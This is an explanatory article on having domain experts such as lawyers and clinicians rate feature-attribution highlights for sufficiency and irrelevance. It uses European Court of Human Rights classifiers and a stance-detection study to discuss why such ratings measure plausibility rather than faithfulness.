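# Asking domain experts to rate feature-attribution explanations for sufficiency and irrelevance

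## What feature attributions are and what experts are asked about them

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method gives each part of the input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. In a text, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software usually highlights the high-scoring words in colour, so that a person checking the output can quickly see which parts of the text it was based on. One way to evaluate the highlights is to show them to a domain expert, such as a human rights lawyer or a physician, and ask for a rating on a short scale.

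The running example comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints from individuals who claim that a state has violated their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Each judgment has a section that sets out the facts. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers on about 11,000 of these sections. In the simplest version of the task, the classifier takes in the facts and outputs the estimated probability that the court found at least one article of the Convention violated. It produces no legal argument, so a lawyer who receives "violation, 0.90" can examine only the probability and the facts. Highlights are an attempt to show which parts of the facts influenced the probability.

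### How a token gets its score

For a text of *n* tokens, an attribution is a list of *n* numbers, one per token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts the methods that produce these lists into families. Some delete or replace tokens and measure the change in the output. Others use the model's gradients, fit a simple model that approximates the original near the input, average a token's effect over many combinations of other tokens (Shapley methods), or use the attention weights with which the model combines information from its tokens.

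Deletion is the easier of the two. Take an invented sentence of ten tokens: "In March police beat the handcuffed applicant until he fainted". Suppose that the classifier outputs 0.90 for a violation. Delete "beat", run the classifier again, and suppose that the output is now 0.62. The score of "beat" is the difference, 0.28. In symbols, with *F* for the classifier, *x* for the full text and *x* without *i* for the text that lacks token *i*:

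$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\text{without } i})$$

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scored the words of film reviews on this principle, but used the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label instead of the plain difference in output in the formula above. It compared three networks trained on the same reviews, and the word "masterpiece" scored 104 in one, 32 in another and 3.3 in the third. So a score describes how a model uses a word, not the word itself. Scores can also be negative. In one favourable review, which mentioned that a film "evokes shame" among its characters, "shame" scored -0.84 because the network classified the review better without it.

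Deletion can give low scores to text the classifier depends on. If the facts report the same beating twice, deleting either report leaves the other in place, so the output hardly changes and both reports score near zero.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues used integrated gradients, a gradient method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so one can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the input can mislead, because the output may have levelled off there. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient at that point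 attributes none of the rise to the variable, although the variable caused all of it.

Integrated gradients instead adds up the slopes along the whole way from a reference point to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the input and *x′* is the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The subscript *i* picks out one number in each. The factor in front of the integral is the difference between this number's values in the input and the baseline. The variable *α* runs from 0 to 1 and marks the position on the straight line between the two. The network receives the baseline at 0, the real input at 1, and a blend in between. The fraction is the slope of the output *F* with respect to number *i* at that position, and the integral averages the slopes over the line.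 In the one-variable example, the difference is 2 and the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

The scores always sum to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*, the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. If the classifier outputs 0.90 for the case and 0.10 for the baseline, the scores sum to 0.80. The computation approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using this sum to check it. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%. An embedding has many numbers (768 per token in the court classifiers), and adding up their scores gives one score for the token.

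For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, which no real word has, as the baseline. They justify this by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. A different baseline changes both factors of the formula and can change which words rank highest.

The choice of method matters just as much. Suppose that an output is the smaller of two quantities, as when a violation requires two conditions and the weaker one sets the limit. If the quantities are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, the output is 1. Deletion gives each quantity a score of 1, because setting either to zero reduces the output to zero. Integrated gradients gives 1 to the smaller quantity and nothing to the larger, while a Shapley method gives each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work through the last two answers, acknowledge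 that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective. All three answers are calculated correctly, but they reflect different reasonable meanings of "contribution", and a lawyer who looks at coloured words cannot tell which meaning produced the colours.

### From scores to a highlight display

Fact sections run to many paragraphs, so a list of scores for every token would be too long to read easily, and someone has to turn the scores into highlights on the text. One option is a colour scale, which shows gradations in the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues printed words with positive scores in red, those with negative scores in blue and neutral words in grey. Another option is to mark every token whose score exceeds a threshold, without showing gradations. A third is to mark a fixed number of top-scoring tokens.

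The table gives invented integrated-gradients scores for the ten-token sentence, which sum to 0.80. A threshold of 0.05 marks five tokens. The last column gives an imaginary lawyer's opinion.

| Token | Score | Marked at 0.05 | Relevant to the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.00 | | |
| March | 0.14 | yes | |
| police | 0.17 | yes | yes |
| beat | 0.26 | yes | yes |
| the | 0.00 | | |
| handcuffed | 0.03 | | yes |
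| applicant | 0.08 | yes | |
| until | 0.01 | | |
| he | -0.01 | | |
| fainted | 0.12 | yes | yes |

A threshold can also leave an explanation empty if no token's score reaches it. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) studied medical coding, the assignment of standard diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records. They chose each threshold to match human annotations on a separate set of records. When they used attention weights as scores for an ordinarily trained model, 21.1% of the explanations were empty. Their method, AttInGrad, which multiplies attention weights by a gradient-based score, reduced that share to 3.0%.

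### The two questions

Experts who rate highlights usually give two ratings: sufficiency, which is whether the highlights cover enough of the evidence for the outcome, and irrelevance, which is how much irrelevant text they mark. T.Y.S.S and colleagues asked a specialist in the Strasbourg court's case law for both ratings on a scale from -2 to 2, where a higher number is better for both.

The questions resemble two standard measures from information retrieval. Recall is the share of the relevant items that a search finds, and precision is the share of the found items that are relevant. In the table the lawyer considers four tokens relevant and the display marks five, of which three are relevant:

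$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60$$

Leaving out "handcuffed" lowers recall and should lower the sufficiency rating. Including "March" and "applicant" lowers precision and should lower the irrelevance rating. Both questions are needed because a display can easily satisfy one alone, either by marking the whole text (perfect recall) or by marking only "beat" (perfect precision).

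Changing the threshold changes both recall and precision, even though the model and its scores stay the same. At a threshold of 0.15, only "police" and "beat" remain, with a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 1.00. At 0.02, "handcuffed" is added to the original five words, and recall rises to 1.00 and precision to 0.67. An expert who rates a display is therefore rating the model, the attribution method and the threshold together.

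The resemblance to recall and precision is limited. At a recall of 0.75, a lawyer may find "police", "beat" and "fainted" sufficient and give full marks, or may consider the missing handcuffs central to the complaint and give a low rating, because lawyers, unlike recall and precision, don't give every token equal weight. Experts asked how much irrelevant text there is may also judge by the number of irrelevant words, whereas precision is a proportion. Ten irrelevant words give a precision of 0.5 among twenty highlighted words, but 0.95 among two hundred.

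If an expert marks the relevant passages in advance, one can calculate a method's precision and recall. Edin and colleagues did this for hospital records. On the ordinarily trained model, AttInGrad reached a precision of 40.7% and a recall of 42.5%, while attention weights alone reached 35.9% and 37.7%. But their annotators did not mark every relevant passage. If a record mentioned hypertension several times, an annotator might mark only the first mention, and a method that highlighted the second lost precision even though its choice was sound. An expert who looks at the finished highlights can give credit for the second mention, but then nobody else can inspect the standard of relevance the expert applied.

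### Why the raters are experts

Ordinary readers can annotate many texts. In most of the highlight datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) list in *Teach Me to Explain*, crowd workers marked the words that make, for example, a film review negative or a factual claim false. Experts annotated others, including datasets of scientific claims and European Court of Human Rights cases.

A word's everyday meaning does not determine its legal relevance. T.Y.S.S and colleagues gave their expert lists of words that predicted outcomes in the data and asked her which could play a part in legal reasoning. She rejected "March" and also "religious", which a lay reader would probably approve if it were highlighted in a case about a religious community. She rejected "religious" because the word alone does not indicate the content of a norm. Restrictions on religion can come up under several articles of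 the Convention, and in "religious freedom" the legally relevant word is "freedom". Medical coding, which has more than 140,000 possible codes and records thousands of words long, raises the same difficulty.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) tests whether a language model could be a cheaper substitute for the lawyer on cases from the same court, and concludes that current open-weight models are not yet reliable enough. It also finds that the passages extraction methods select differ sharply from the reasons legal professionals rely on.

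### Plausible, faithful, and two kinds of sufficiency

The lawyer knows the law but not how the classifier works internally. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Suppose the classifier relies on "March" because of some accident in the data. A faithful display marks the word and is rated worse for irrelevance, while a display that hides it is rated better but misinforms the lawyer. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example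 of a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and believes that the explanation shows how the model arrived at it.

Researchers also try to measure faithfulness automatically, and one common automatic score is called "sufficiency" too. It measures, without any expert, how well the model keeps its prediction when given only the highlighted tokens. If the classifier still outputs 0.88 for a violation when it receives only the word "March", that highlight is sufficient by the automatic score, although no lawyer would call it sufficient evidence of anything. The scales can also run in opposite directions. Edin and colleagues report the automatic score in a form where lower is better, while higher is better on the lawyer's scale. In what follows, *sufficiency rating* means the expert's judgement of whether the highlights cover enough evidence, and *sufficiency metric* means the automatic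 score.

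## Deciding what claim the ratings are meant to support

An expert rates a display, but the people who run the study usually want to conclude something about the model, the attribution method or the users. They might want to make any of four claims:

- The highlights look right to experts.
- The model relies on legitimate evidence.
- The attribution method is faithful.
- The highlights help users.

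Ratings are direct evidence only that the highlights look right to the people who rated them. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes an earlier study in which a clinician read four 14-token extracts from a hospital discharge summary, one for each model, and marked each as informative or not. The results show which extracts one clinician found informative, but not whether the models depended on them.

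A lawyer might approve equally of two displays for the same case, one highlighting "police beat" and the other "handcuffed" and "fainted". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that language models give of their own outputs, argues that evaluations of plausibility should accept several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous or subjective. Ratings can do this more easily than a comparison with one fixed set of gold highlights (passages an expert marked as relevant in advance). But if the lawyer would approve of either display, her approval can't show which words the classifier used.

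Testing faithfulness requires a different kind of reference. The research centre DFKI makes this distinction on the companion website to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations. Comparing an explanation with a reference tests fidelity, or faithfulness, if the process that generated the data determines the right explanation, and plausibility if the reference comes from human judgement.

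Finding out whether highlights help users requires observing users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, say that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate and then discard them. An explanation that a clinician considers relevant may still be of no use to her. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, give the example of a long hospital stay, which indicates a higher risk of deterioration but which no clinician can act on. Their checklist therefore has clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability separately, and it includes correctness as another item. The first item is for developers to state the purpose of the explanations.

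### Four combinations of model and attribution

In most studies of highlights, researchers hope to learn about the model or the attribution method. Given the invented sentence "In March police beat the handcuffed applicant until he fainted", the classifier outputs a high probability of a violation. The reason may be the beating, which is legitimate evidence, or "March", which is a shortcut (a feature that predicts the outcome in the data but has no legitimate bearing on it). In either case, the attribution may or may not be faithful. The table shows how a competent lawyer would rate the display in each combination.

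| | Faithful attribution | Unfaithful attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses evidence | Marks "police", "beat" and "fainted": high rating | High if the marks happen to fall on evidence, low if they fall on "March" or "applicant" |
| Model uses a shortcut | Marks "March": low rating | High if the marks happen to fall on evidence, low if they fall on other irrelevant words |

When an attribution is faithful, an expert's rating of it reflects how the model reasons. The rating is then useful for judging the model, but using it to judge the attribution method penalises the method for the model's faults. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this unfair to the method, because a faithful explanation of a model that reasons implausibly has to look implausible.

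When the attribution is unfaithful, the rating depends on where the marks happen to fall. They can fall on evidence quite often, because a method can respond to the text or image without responding to the model. The same study mentions edge detectors, which trace the outlines in an image. The outlines look like a sensible explanation of a classifier's output, although an edge detector doesn't use the classifier. A legal counterpart would be a program that marks every occurrence of words from a list of violent acts, such as "beat". Lawyers would probably approve of its highlights for any classifier, including one that outputs random numbers.

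Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. It does the most harm when the model uses a shortcut, because the lawyer sees "beat" highlighted and concludes that the classifier took the beating into account. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the ethical concern that such explanations could spread false knowledge among users.

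High and low ratings are thus each possible in three of the four combinations, so nobody can tell from a low rating alone whether the model or the attribution is at fault. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, credits this point to Gilpin and colleagues, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) adds that looking at the explanation can't settle the question. If the attribution method is at fault, a team that retrains its classifier after poor ratings is changing a part that worked, and it will still get poor explanations of the new classifier.

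*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* uses low ratings from experts to argue that models' reasons differ from those of lawyers. This argument depends on the paper's automatic faithfulness scores, because an unfaithful extraction method could have produced the same low ratings even if the model's reasons were sound.

A third possible cause of low ratings is that the experts lack relevant knowledge. *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes a heat map, an image with its important regions in colour, that highlights tissue outside a brain tumour. The model may have found a real connection between that tissue and the tumour's grade, but a doctor who doesn't know of the connection will find the map implausible.

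### An example with invented probabilities

How much should a high rating change one's opinion of a model? All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before the study the probability that the model uses evidence is 0.5, and that otherwise it uses a shortcut. A faithful display looks right to the expert with probability 0.9 if the model uses evidence and 0.1 if it uses a shortcut. An unfaithful display looks right with probability 0.7 either way. Let *f* be the share of displays that are faithful. Then the probabilities of a high rating are:

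$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{evidence}) = 0.9f + 0.7(1-f)$$

$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{shortcut}) = 0.1f + 0.7(1-f)$$

Because the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule reduces to a simple ratio:

$$P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{P(\text{high} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{high} \mid \text{evidence}) + P(\text{high} \mid \text{shortcut})}$$

If 60% of the displays are faithful, the probability of a high rating is 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82 for a model that uses evidence and 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34 for a model that uses a shortcut. A high rating then raises the probability that the model uses evidence from 0.5 to 0.82 / 1.16, or about 0.71. If 20% are faithful, the probabilities of a high rating are 0.74 and 0.58, and a high rating raises the probability that the model uses evidence from 0.5 to only about 0.56.

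| Share of faithful displays | High rating if evidence | High rating if shortcut | Probability of evidence after a high rating | Probability of evidence after a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If none of the displays are faithful, the ratings carry no information about the model, however carefully the expert works. In the two middle rows, a low rating changes the probability more than a high one does because unfaithful displays usually look right in this example. They receive more high ratings than low ones, at the same rates for both models, which makes a high rating less useful for telling the models apart. If unfaithful displays usually looked wrong, a high rating would change the probability more.

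Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a study gathers thousands of ratings for one model and 58% are high. According to the table, this fits a model that uses a shortcut, with 20% of the displays faithful. But if unfaithful displays look right with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7, a model that uses evidence also gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% high ratings with the same share of faithful displays. A larger sample would make the 58% more precise, but telling the two models apart requires knowing how often unfaithful displays look right, which the ratings don't measure.

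A real classifier can use evidence in some cases and a shortcut in others, or both in the same case. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model's process and so must deviate from it for some inputs. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is, either for particular models and tasks or for particular groups of inputs. The share *f* is a crude measure of this kind.

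### Comparing two models or two methods

A single average rating is hard to interpret, so most studies compare averages. They can compare different models using the same attribution method, or different attribution methods on the same model.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues compared court classifiers, using integrated gradients as the attribution method for all of them. This design is appealing because any weakness of the method seems to affect every model alike. In a later version of their paper, retitled *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues compare an attribution method to a telescope, which reveals objects but doesn't create them. By this analogy, if the method stays the same and the explanations improve, the model must have changed.

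This reasoning holds only if the method is equally faithful to both models. Suppose that two classifiers both rely on "March", but 60% of the displays are faithful for the first and 20% for the second. With the invented numbers above, the lawyer gives high ratings to 34% of the displays for the first classifier and 58% for the second. She therefore prefers the second, although the two are equally bad and differ only in how faithfully the method explains them.

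There are good reasons to expect faithfulness to differ between models. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of heat maps usually assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. A list of one score per word can describe a classifier well if it roughly adds up the effects of single words, but badly if it responds to combinations such as "beat" together with "handcuffed". Training a model to ignore a shortcut may change how it combines words as well as what evidence it uses, so the faithfulness of the displays may change too. A researcher who compares models should therefore test faithfulness separately for each one, and ideally repeat the comparison with a different kind of attribution method. If the same model is rated higher under both methods, unequal faithfulness becomes a less likely explanation, though the two methods could share a fault.

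The other design compares methods on the same model, as *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* did with two extraction methods. Differences in ratings then come from the methods, but they reflect how the displays look. Suppose one method's displays are faithful 60% of the time and another's 20% of the time. On a model that uses evidence, the more faithful method gets more high ratings, 82% against 74%. On a model that uses a shortcut, the less faithful method gets more, 58% against 34%. The displays from the program with the list of violent acts might look right 95% of the time and get more high ratings than either method's on both models. Higher ratings for one method therefore show that experts prefer its displays, and a study needs other evidence to call the method faithful.

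Jin and colleagues tested whether choosing attribution methods by how plausible their explanations look can cause harm. They trained five neural networks to grade brain tumours from MRI scans, with an average accuracy of 0.89, and explained them with 16 attribution methods. They measured plausibility as the percentage of important features that fell inside human-drawn tumour outlines. They called an explanation misleading if it was highly plausible but the network gave the correct grade a low probability. Over 370 test instances (74 scans for each of the five networks), methods with higher average plausibility produced a larger share of misleading explanations.

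Part of this result follows from the definition. All 16 methods explain the same predictions, so a method that makes everything look better also makes the wrong predictions look better. The correlation could have disappeared only if the more plausible methods had looked good mainly on correct predictions, and evidently they didn't. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 methods differed in faithfulness, so the pattern may not hold if only faithful methods are compared.

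For 12 methods, average plausibility on the tumour task correlated only moderately with average plausibility on a knee-injury classification task, where the networks had an average accuracy of 0.70. The method that ranks highest on one model may therefore not rank highest on another.

### The dispute over plausibility as a criterion

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, whether as ratings or as gold highlights. An explanation method has to work for wrong predictions too. If the classifier predicts a violation because of "March" in a case where the court found none, the faithful explanation is "March", which no lawyer would have highlighted. Gold highlights show what a model should use, so agreement with them also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

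They don't accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness either, because highlights can help users just by looking more sensible when the model is right. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights never show what the model used.

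The argument that people can't judge faithfulness assumes that they don't know how the model works. This is true of a lawyer who sees only a probability and some coloured words. It is less true of a researcher who planted a shortcut in the training data, since she knows something about what a faithful display should mark. The objection is therefore strongest against studies in which domain experts rate the displays of a model they know nothing about.

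*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds a moral objection. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the model decided, not to be persuaded that it decided correctly. Developers who optimise explanations to be convincing therefore have a different goal from the people who read them.

Jin and colleagues object to judging explanations by their plausibility, even when the explanations are faithful. People normally take a reasonable explanation as a sign that the conclusion is correct, and this often works when the explanation comes from another person. But when Jin and colleagues compared correct and incorrect predictions on two medical imaging tasks, they found no statistical difference in how plausible the explanations were. A doctor who relied on plausibility would then trust wrong predictions as readily as right ones.

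Their data from 35 neurosurgeons suggest that doctors do rely on it. Each neurosurgeon graded tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then after seeing the model's grade with a heat map. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the coloured area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed. An analysis that adjusted for each scan's difficulty also indicated that plausible maps made agreement more likely. But it didn't adjust for the doctor's initial opinion, and a doctor already convinced that the model was wrong may have rated the map low for that reason. As Jin and colleagues note, the study also couldn't distinguish doctors who accepted the model's advice from doctors who reached the same grade on their own.

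Defenders of plausibility reply that people can't use an explanation that makes no sense to them. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility a necessary condition for every purpose of explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) offers a reason, which is that an explanation has to be understandable to be useful, and people make sense of things through what seems plausible to them. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that the users it studied never asked how the algorithm worked, and suggests that research on faithfulness pursues a kind of understanding they don't want. It also records an expert's worry that a false explanation could be fatal in medicine, and treats plausibility as only one of five qualities that an explanation may need.

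Jin and colleagues accept that plausible highlights are easier to understand, but they attribute this to what the reader adds. A heat map shows only a region and a prediction. The doctor has to infer that the region shows a certain kind of tissue and that such tissue indicates a severe tumour, which she can do only if the region is familiar. Jin and colleagues would therefore add a description of what the model found in the region, rather than move the highlights to where doctors expect them. They also found that neurosurgeons preferred maps that missed important regions to maps that included irrelevant ones, because the irrelevant regions confused them. If lawyers react similarly, a display that marks too little may be easier to use than one that marks too much, even if it gets a lower sufficiency rating.

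The argument from use also has a drawback, since plausibility may make people both more willing to use an explanation and less likely to check it. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on research into how people make sense of events and concludes that they settle for a plausible account instead of searching for an accurate one. Its example is a radiologist whose model relies on spurious correlations, and who may not try to interpret the heat map accurately.

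Another defence is that implausible highlights can reveal shortcuts. A lawyer who sees "March" highlighted has found a possible fault that the classifier's accuracy would not have shown. Jin and colleagues agree with this use and suggest judging attribution methods by how closely plausibility tracks what a user wants to detect, such as a wrong prediction or a bias in the model. For wrong predictions, the correlations were modest, at about 0.3 to 0.4 for the 16 methods on the tumour task.

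The search for shortcuts also depends on faithfulness. In the invented example, a low rating raises the probability of a shortcut from 0.5 to 0.79 if 60% of the displays are faithful, but only to 0.62 if 20% are. Searching for shortcuts also calls for handling the ratings differently. An average may hide the few displays that mark "March" among hundreds of good ones, so a study looking for shortcuts would pick out those displays and check whether changing the word changes the classifier's output.

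## The two rating scales, their origin and their wording

The two questions that T.Y.S.S and colleagues put to their legal expert come from research on newspaper comments. Jayaram and Allaway (2021), in *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*, trained classifiers to detect whether a comment from *The New York Times* is for or against something, such as marijuana. They wanted a classifier that relies on the words people would rely on, so they had crowd workers select the most important words in 519 of the training comments. The training procedure then penalised one classifier for giving its attribution scores to other words. For a comment of *m* words, the penalty is essentially a mean squared difference:

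$$\Omega = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j - s_j)^2$$

Here *a* is a word's share of all the attribution in the comment, and *s* is its share of the workers' selections. A second classifier was trained on the same comments without the penalty.

The attribution scores were attention weights, averaged over the whole network. Attention weights are often unfaithful, so Jayaram and Allaway tested them by masking the highest-scoring words. Both classifiers' performance fell faster than when they masked random words. The difference was larger for the penalised classifier, so its displays may have been somewhat more faithful as well as more plausible.

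The ratings covered 40 test comments that both classifiers had classified correctly. Two researchers in natural language processing rated each display on three five-step scales. They weren't domain experts, but judging a newspaper comment hardly requires domain expertise. The scales were congruity (how well the explanation matches the stance), sufficiency ("whether enough words are selected that a human could infer the stance") and irrelevance ("how often irrelevant words are selected").

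Jayaram and Allaway converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 2. The penalised classifier scored 1.12 for congruity and 1.18 for sufficiency, while the other scored 0.18 for both. For irrelevance, where lower is better, the penalised classifier scored 1.06 and the other 1.71. The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.316 for congruity, 0.311 for sufficiency and 0.136 for irrelevance.

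They also tested whether the penalty could replace human raters, since a computer can calculate it for any comment that crowd workers have annotated. The ratings correlated only weakly with the square root of the penalty, with magnitudes from about 0.18 to 0.33. The paper reports a positive correlation with sufficiency and treats this as the desired direction, but a larger penalty means a poorer match, so the sign was probably reversed. Disagreement between raters may partly explain the weak correlations, because it limits how strongly the ratings can correlate with any measure.

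### The study of court cases

T.Y.S.S and colleagues dropped congruity and kept the other two questions. They wanted to stop a classifier from using shortcuts, so they first looked for words that could serve as shortcuts. They trained small decision trees to predict the court's decisions from single words, collected the words the trees used, removed those words from the data and trained new trees. After several rounds, they had the lists from which their expert rejected "March" and "religious". For the task on which she later rated the displays, she rejected 18 words in all, including "february" and "letter".

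They then trained a classifier with three auxiliary networks attached to it. From the classifier's internal representation of the facts, these networks try to guess which state the complaint is against, how long the text is and which of the rejected words it contains. The part of the classifier that produces the representation learns to minimise:

$$L_{\text{outcome}} - \sum_{k} \lambda_k L_k$$

The first term is the error in predicting the court's decision. Each *L* in the sum is the error of one auxiliary network, weighted by *λ*. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the auxiliary networks make larger errors, so training favours a representation that contains information about the decision but little about the state, the length or the rejected words. T.Y.S.S and colleagues call this deconfounding. They compared the deconfounded model with a plain model of the same design without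 auxiliary networks. They trained both on texts without paragraph numbers, which had turned out to be another shortcut.

In the task they chose for the ratings, a model receives the facts of a case and the Convention articles the applicant invokes, and predicts which of ten articles the court found violated. They sampled 20 cases from the validation set and 20 from the test set. Each set of 20 had two cases per article, one where the court found a violation and one where it found none.

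This sample represents all ten articles equally, unlike the data. Applicants invoked Article 6, the right to a fair trial, in 60% of the training cases, and the court found a violation in 85% of those. They invoked Article 9, on freedom of religion, in 0.9%. Sampling equally keeps the average from reflecting only fair-trial cases, but the average no longer describes a typical case in the data.

The expert rated randomised displays of both models' integrated-gradients scores from -2 to 2. The average sufficiency rating was 0.150 for the plain model and 0.550 for the deconfounded one. The average irrelevance rating, where higher is better, was 0.475 for the plain model and 0.625 for the deconfounded one. The table shows these results beside those for the newspaper comments, converted to the same scale assuming that Jayaram and Allaway's own conversion was linear.

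| Texts and model | Sufficiency | Irrelevance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, without the penalty | -1.64 | -1.42 |
| Comments, with the penalty | 0.36 | -0.12 |
| Court cases, plain | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Court cases, deconfounded | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The penalty improved the ratings of the comments by 2.0 steps for sufficiency and 1.3 for irrelevance. Deconfounding improved the ratings of the court cases by 0.40 and 0.15 steps, and the second figure is a total of only six steps over 40 cases. One likely reason is that the penalty showed the classifier which words to use, whereas deconfounding only discourages certain words. A model trained not to use "March" may start using "beat", but it may also start using another shortcut that nobody has listed. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that their model used such unlisted shortcuts to some extent.

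They also compared the models with gold highlights, using 50 test cases in which experts had marked the relevant paragraphs for an earlier study. Their measure, precision@Oracle, selects as many paragraphs as the experts marked in each case. If the experts marked six, it takes the six paragraphs with the highest attribution and calculates what percentage of them the experts marked. Precision and recall are equal because the two sets are always the same size.

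The plain model scored 41.86 and the deconfounded model 44.91, while random choice scored 36.65. The difference between the two models is weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.071). The earlier experts also made the gold highlights for a slightly different purpose. They marked paragraphs that indicate what the applicant alleges, which may differ from the facts that decided the case.

### A rater who helped to build the model

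Oana Ichim, the paper's third author, was the expert who named the shortcuts. She also marked gold paragraphs for another task in the paper. The paper identifies the rater only as "our ECtHR expert", who is almost certainly also Ichim.

This makes the comparison partly circular. The training discouraged the deconfounded model from using words that Ichim considered irrelevant, and then she judged how many irrelevant words each model used. If she rejects "religious" in a list, she will probably reject it in a display too. Another lawyer might accept the word and see less difference between the models. Her ratings can show that the training had the intended effect by her own standard, which was not guaranteed, because the model could have replaced the rejected words with others she disliked just as much. Finding out whether lawyers in general would prefer the deconfounded model requires raters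 who have never seen the list. The experiment on newspaper comments had less of this problem, because crowd workers chose the words and researchers rated the displays.

Randomising the displays was sensible, but it may not have hidden which model was which. T.Y.S.S and colleagues report that the plain model's high scores fell on scattered single words, while the deconfounded model's covered longer stretches of text. After a few pairs, a rater could learn to recognise the models, and a co-author knows which one is supposed to be better.

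If Ichim had simply rewarded the absence of the words on her list, though, the irrelevance rating would probably have improved most. Instead, the sufficiency rating improved more. Some of that improvement may come from the longer highlighted stretches rather than a better choice of words, because highlighting more text usually covers more of the evidence.

Jayaram and Allaway partly controlled how many words were marked by setting a cutoff that would mark roughly one word in eight. They gave a lighter mark to words whose scores were close to the cutoff, so if a classifier gives most words nearly the same score, many words can be lightly marked. They examined 50 wrong predictions by the penalised classifier and found too few or too many marked words in 46% of the displays.

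### What the wording leaves open

In Jayaram and Allaway's sufficiency question, a reader has to infer the stance from the selected words. T.Y.S.S and colleagues changed the question to "Is a sufficiently large set of tokens focused on to arrive at the prediction?" They don't specify who arrives at the prediction. If it is the model, the question is about what the sufficiency metric measures, which a lawyer can't determine by reading. The phrase "sufficiently large set" may also lead lawyers to judge how much text is highlighted, even though a few well-chosen words could be enough.

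Even a question about the reader needs to specify what the reader knows about the case. When Ichim marked paragraphs for the other task, she already knew many of the decisions. A lawyer who remembers a case can fill in the story from "police" and "beat", but one new to it may need several more words.

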